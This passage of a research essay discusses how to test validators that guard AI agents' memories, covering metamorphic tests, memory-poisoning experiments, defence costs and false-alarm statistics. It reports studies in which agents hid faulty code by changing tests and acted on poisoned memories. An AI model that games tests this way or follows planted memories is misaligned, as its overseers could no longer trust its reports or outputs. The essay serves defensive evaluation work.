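These refund tasks resemble a contrast set, a method from language research. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends making small changes to an existing test item so that the right answer changes. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every item in the set right. Across ten datasets, performance was up to 25 per cent lower on contrast sets than on the original tests.

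Gardner and colleagues want experts to write the changes without looking at a model's answers, so that the set does not target one model's quirks. Writing roughly 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. They also caution that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but even a perfect score doesn't prove that it is right, because nobody can write every nearby case.

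Contrast sets need a known answer for each item. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, does without one. As Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains, the tester specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way:

$$R_i \Rightarrow R_o$$

Here $R_i$ is the relation between two inputs and $R_o$ is the relation that should then hold between their outputs.

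To test the refund rule, the tester runs the agent on an old request, then changes only the customer's name and runs the agent again. The outcome should be the same, whatever the right decision was. The tester then takes a case in which the agent paid during an outage and changes only the state of the sales system, from down to working. Now the agent should look up the purchase before it pays. The shop could use these two relations to turn thousands of old requests into tests without having staff judge each one.

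The test should compare the agent's actions, not the wording of its replies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does this by treating two requests as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state.

Another relation could test the validator directly. Evidence that supports a rule in all situations also supports it in some of them. So a validator that accepts "refunds need no receipt" should, given the same evidence, also accept "refunds need no receipt during an outage". If it accepts only the broad rule, something is wrong, unless it deliberately rejects rules that are too narrow to be useful.

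Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, which failed 18 per cent of them on average. The group checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62 per cent were real errors, partly because rewording an input can change its meaning. An agent can also pass these tests by being consistently wrong. If it refuses every refund, for example, it will pass a test that changes only the customer's name, so some cases with known answers are still needed. Terragni lists metamorphic relations for agents as future work.

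### No memory, clean memory and poisoned memory

Comparing an attacked agent with one that has no memory mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of having a memory. Suppose an agent wrongly pays 2 per cent of refunds with no memory, 12 per cent with a clean memory and 30 per cent with a poisoned one. Of the 28-point increase, clean memory accounts for 10 points and the attack for 18.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of ordinary memory causing harm in simulated science tasks. An agent stored advice that it may need a lighter, fire source or oven to change a substance's state, although some of those tasks require cooling.

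Noor and Jiang compared clean and poisoned versions of Self-Evolving Defense. They also ran the agent without memory, which confirmed that it could complete all the test tasks.

The run without memory also keeps testers from overrating a repair. Zhang and Lin had agents fail a task, correct it with feedback, and then start a related task with a memory of either the failed or the corrected attempt. On ThinkingBox, a benchmark of business workflows, agents given the full history of the failed attempt succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks, and agents given the full history of the corrected attempt succeeded on 67. Agents with no memory of the earlier task succeeded on 42. On 46 tasks, agents failed with the failed history but succeeded with the corrected one, and they also succeeded on 22 of those tasks with no memory. On two versions of another benchmark, APEX, agents did slightly worse with the corrected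 full history than with no memory.

A validator could seem to improve an agent when it only removes a bad memory and restores what the agent could do before. A full comparison would therefore have five conditions: no memory, clean memory with and without the validator, and poisoned memory with and without the validator. Comparing the two clean-memory conditions shows how much the validator reduces the agent's performance when nobody attacks.

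### Batches, stages and later sessions

Obsessive Experience Poisoning had little effect when attack cases made up only a small part of a reflection batch, so a result from one mixture may not hold for others. The tester should keep the batch size fixed and vary the share of misleading cases from none to all, including the share expected in real use. Cases with the same cause, such as ten refunds from one outage, should count as one event.

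Liang and colleagues varied the number of sessions instead. Their agents updated outdated software tests to match correct code and kept a note on how to do it. Later, correct tests revealed faulty code. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 11.0 per cent of trials. This rose to 52.0 per cent after one earlier session and 99.3 per cent after fifteen. All the earlier sessions taught the same lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary sessions would have weakened the effect.

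The tester should also measure writing, retrieval and use separately, as the two benchmarks do in different ways. The tester can isolate use by putting a memory directly into the agent's input, as Liang and colleagues did. Comparing how the agent behaves with notes and with transcripts can then help to locate the error. In the software tests, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82.3 per cent of trials with its notes but only 0.8 per cent with transcripts of the same sessions, which suggests that the error arose when it wrote the notes. When the task was instead to apply batches of decisions already marked as reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 per cent of the time with either notes or transcripts, so checking the notes alone would not have been enough.

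The tester should then repeat the whole comparison after many benign sessions, using the same number for the clean and poisoned memories. The tester should record both whether a bad rule remains and how strongly it affects the agent, since in Noor and Jiang's study the rule remained even as its effect faded.

### True exceptions and adaptive testing

The test also needs a second outage in which the memory of the first is useful. The validator should get credit only if the lesson is still in memory and the agent uses it correctly.

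One memory can contain both a lesson to keep and one that applies only in some cases. In ThinkingBox, agents learned to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, which remained right even when the next customer needed a different decision. When agents had the full history, correcting the first attempt cut violations of this procedure on the second task from 55 to two. In a finance task from APEX, by contrast, the memory contained an approved method of full-year discounting. The next request called for mid-year discounting, but the agent calculated both versions and used the full-year result. A test should score such lessons separately, because discarding the whole memory would also lose the useful procedure.

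Fixed tests show only how a validator handles cases that somebody thought of beforehand. SENTINEL, for example, lost most of its protection against an attacker who knew its patterns. A tester should therefore know how the validator works and be able to revise cases after seeing its decisions on a practice set. The final measurement should use new tasks and allow the same number of attempts against each validator. The tester should also look for sound lessons that the validator rejects. A separate fixed set, written without reference to any validator, would keep the results comparable.

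### What four defences cost without an attack

Most studies of defences focus on attacks. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how much four simple defences worsened an agent's performance on ordinary conversations. The agent used the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Mem0 memory system. It read the first 150 turns of each of five conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues, and then answered 255 questions in total. Bhowmik ran each condition three times.

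- **Sanitisation** blocked messages that matched any of eight text patterns typical of prompt injection.
- **Provenance checking** blocked messages that did not come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** had a model judge each message before the agent stored anything from it.
- **Reranking** had a model judge each retrieved memory and drop any it distrusted. The model saw neither the question nor the message behind the memory.

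The table compares each defence with an undefended agent. Accuracy covers the 200 questions that the conversations could answer.

| Defence | Accuracy change, points (95% interval) | Extra tokens | Items wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
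| Reranking | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories judged |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy, though a loss of a few points could have gone undetected. The defences didn't detectably worsen results on the other 55 questions either, which the agent should have declined to answer. Bhowmik doesn't count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking one message changes what the agent stores from later ones, and such differences can be large by chance. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 9.1 points even with provenance checking, which never blocked anything.

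Accuracy also didn't reflect much of what the reranker did. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9 per cent of questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two should have been dropped. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those cases involved a question that the undefended agent got right and the defended agent got wrong.

An earlier version of the study reported that reranking lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the reranking condition had used a different model from the undefended agent, and that the difference in models alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. A comparison of validators therefore has to use the same agent model in every condition.

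These small performance losses may not carry over to other defences or tasks. LoCoMo does not label where messages come from, so the provenance check could not have blocked anything. Bhowmik also cites an AgentDojo result in which false alarms by a prompt-injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. None of the four defences tests a lesson on other tasks, so the study does not measure how much performance a scope check would lose.

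### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when misleading memories are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 memories, of which ten are misleading. A validator stops 80 per cent of the misleading ones and 2 per cent of the rest, close to the reranker's rate in Bhowmik's study. It stops eight misleading memories and about 200 sound ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

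$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.038$$

Fewer than 4 per cent of the validator's alarms are right. On a test set with equal numbers of misleading and sound memories, 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. A balanced test can therefore make a validator look far more precise than it would be in use.

This validator blocks about 25 sound memories for each misleading one, so it is still worth having if a misleading memory does more than 25 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

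As with Self-Evolving Defense, an average can hide which kinds of memories are lost. If 100 of 10,000 sound memories are true exceptions, and the validator rejects half of those exceptions but no other sound memories, its false-alarm rate is only 0.5 per cent. But the agent has lost half of its sound memories of outages and other unusual days.

### What no failures in 60 trials can show

Noor and Jiang's injection failed in all 60 trials against the poisoned defence, but its true success rate could still be about 5 per cent. At that rate, 60 independent trials would all fail about one time in 20, since $0.95^{60}$ is 0.046. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a success.

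The trials also have to be independent. Noor and Jiang tried the injection in six places in each of ten runs, and all the trials in a run shared one memory. If those six always succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent results, and a true rate of up to 26 per cent would remain possible. The right upper limit is probably between 26 per cent and the limit for 60 independent trials.

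Liang and colleagues give a similar warning about their software tests, where the 600 trials at each stage came from only six notes. With Opus 4.8, the agent hid the fault in 8.0 per cent of trials after five sessions, 41.2 per cent after ten and 17.8 per cent after fifteen. Each note accounts for a sixth of the trials, so one or two unusual notes could explain the jump at ten sessions. Testers who can run only a limited number of trials would learn more from trying a few tasks on each of many notes than from testing a few notes hundreds of times.

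Testing for rare false alarms requires even larger samples. To show that a validator's false-alarm rate is below 0.08 per cent, a tester would have to run it on about 3,700 independent sound memories and get no false alarms.
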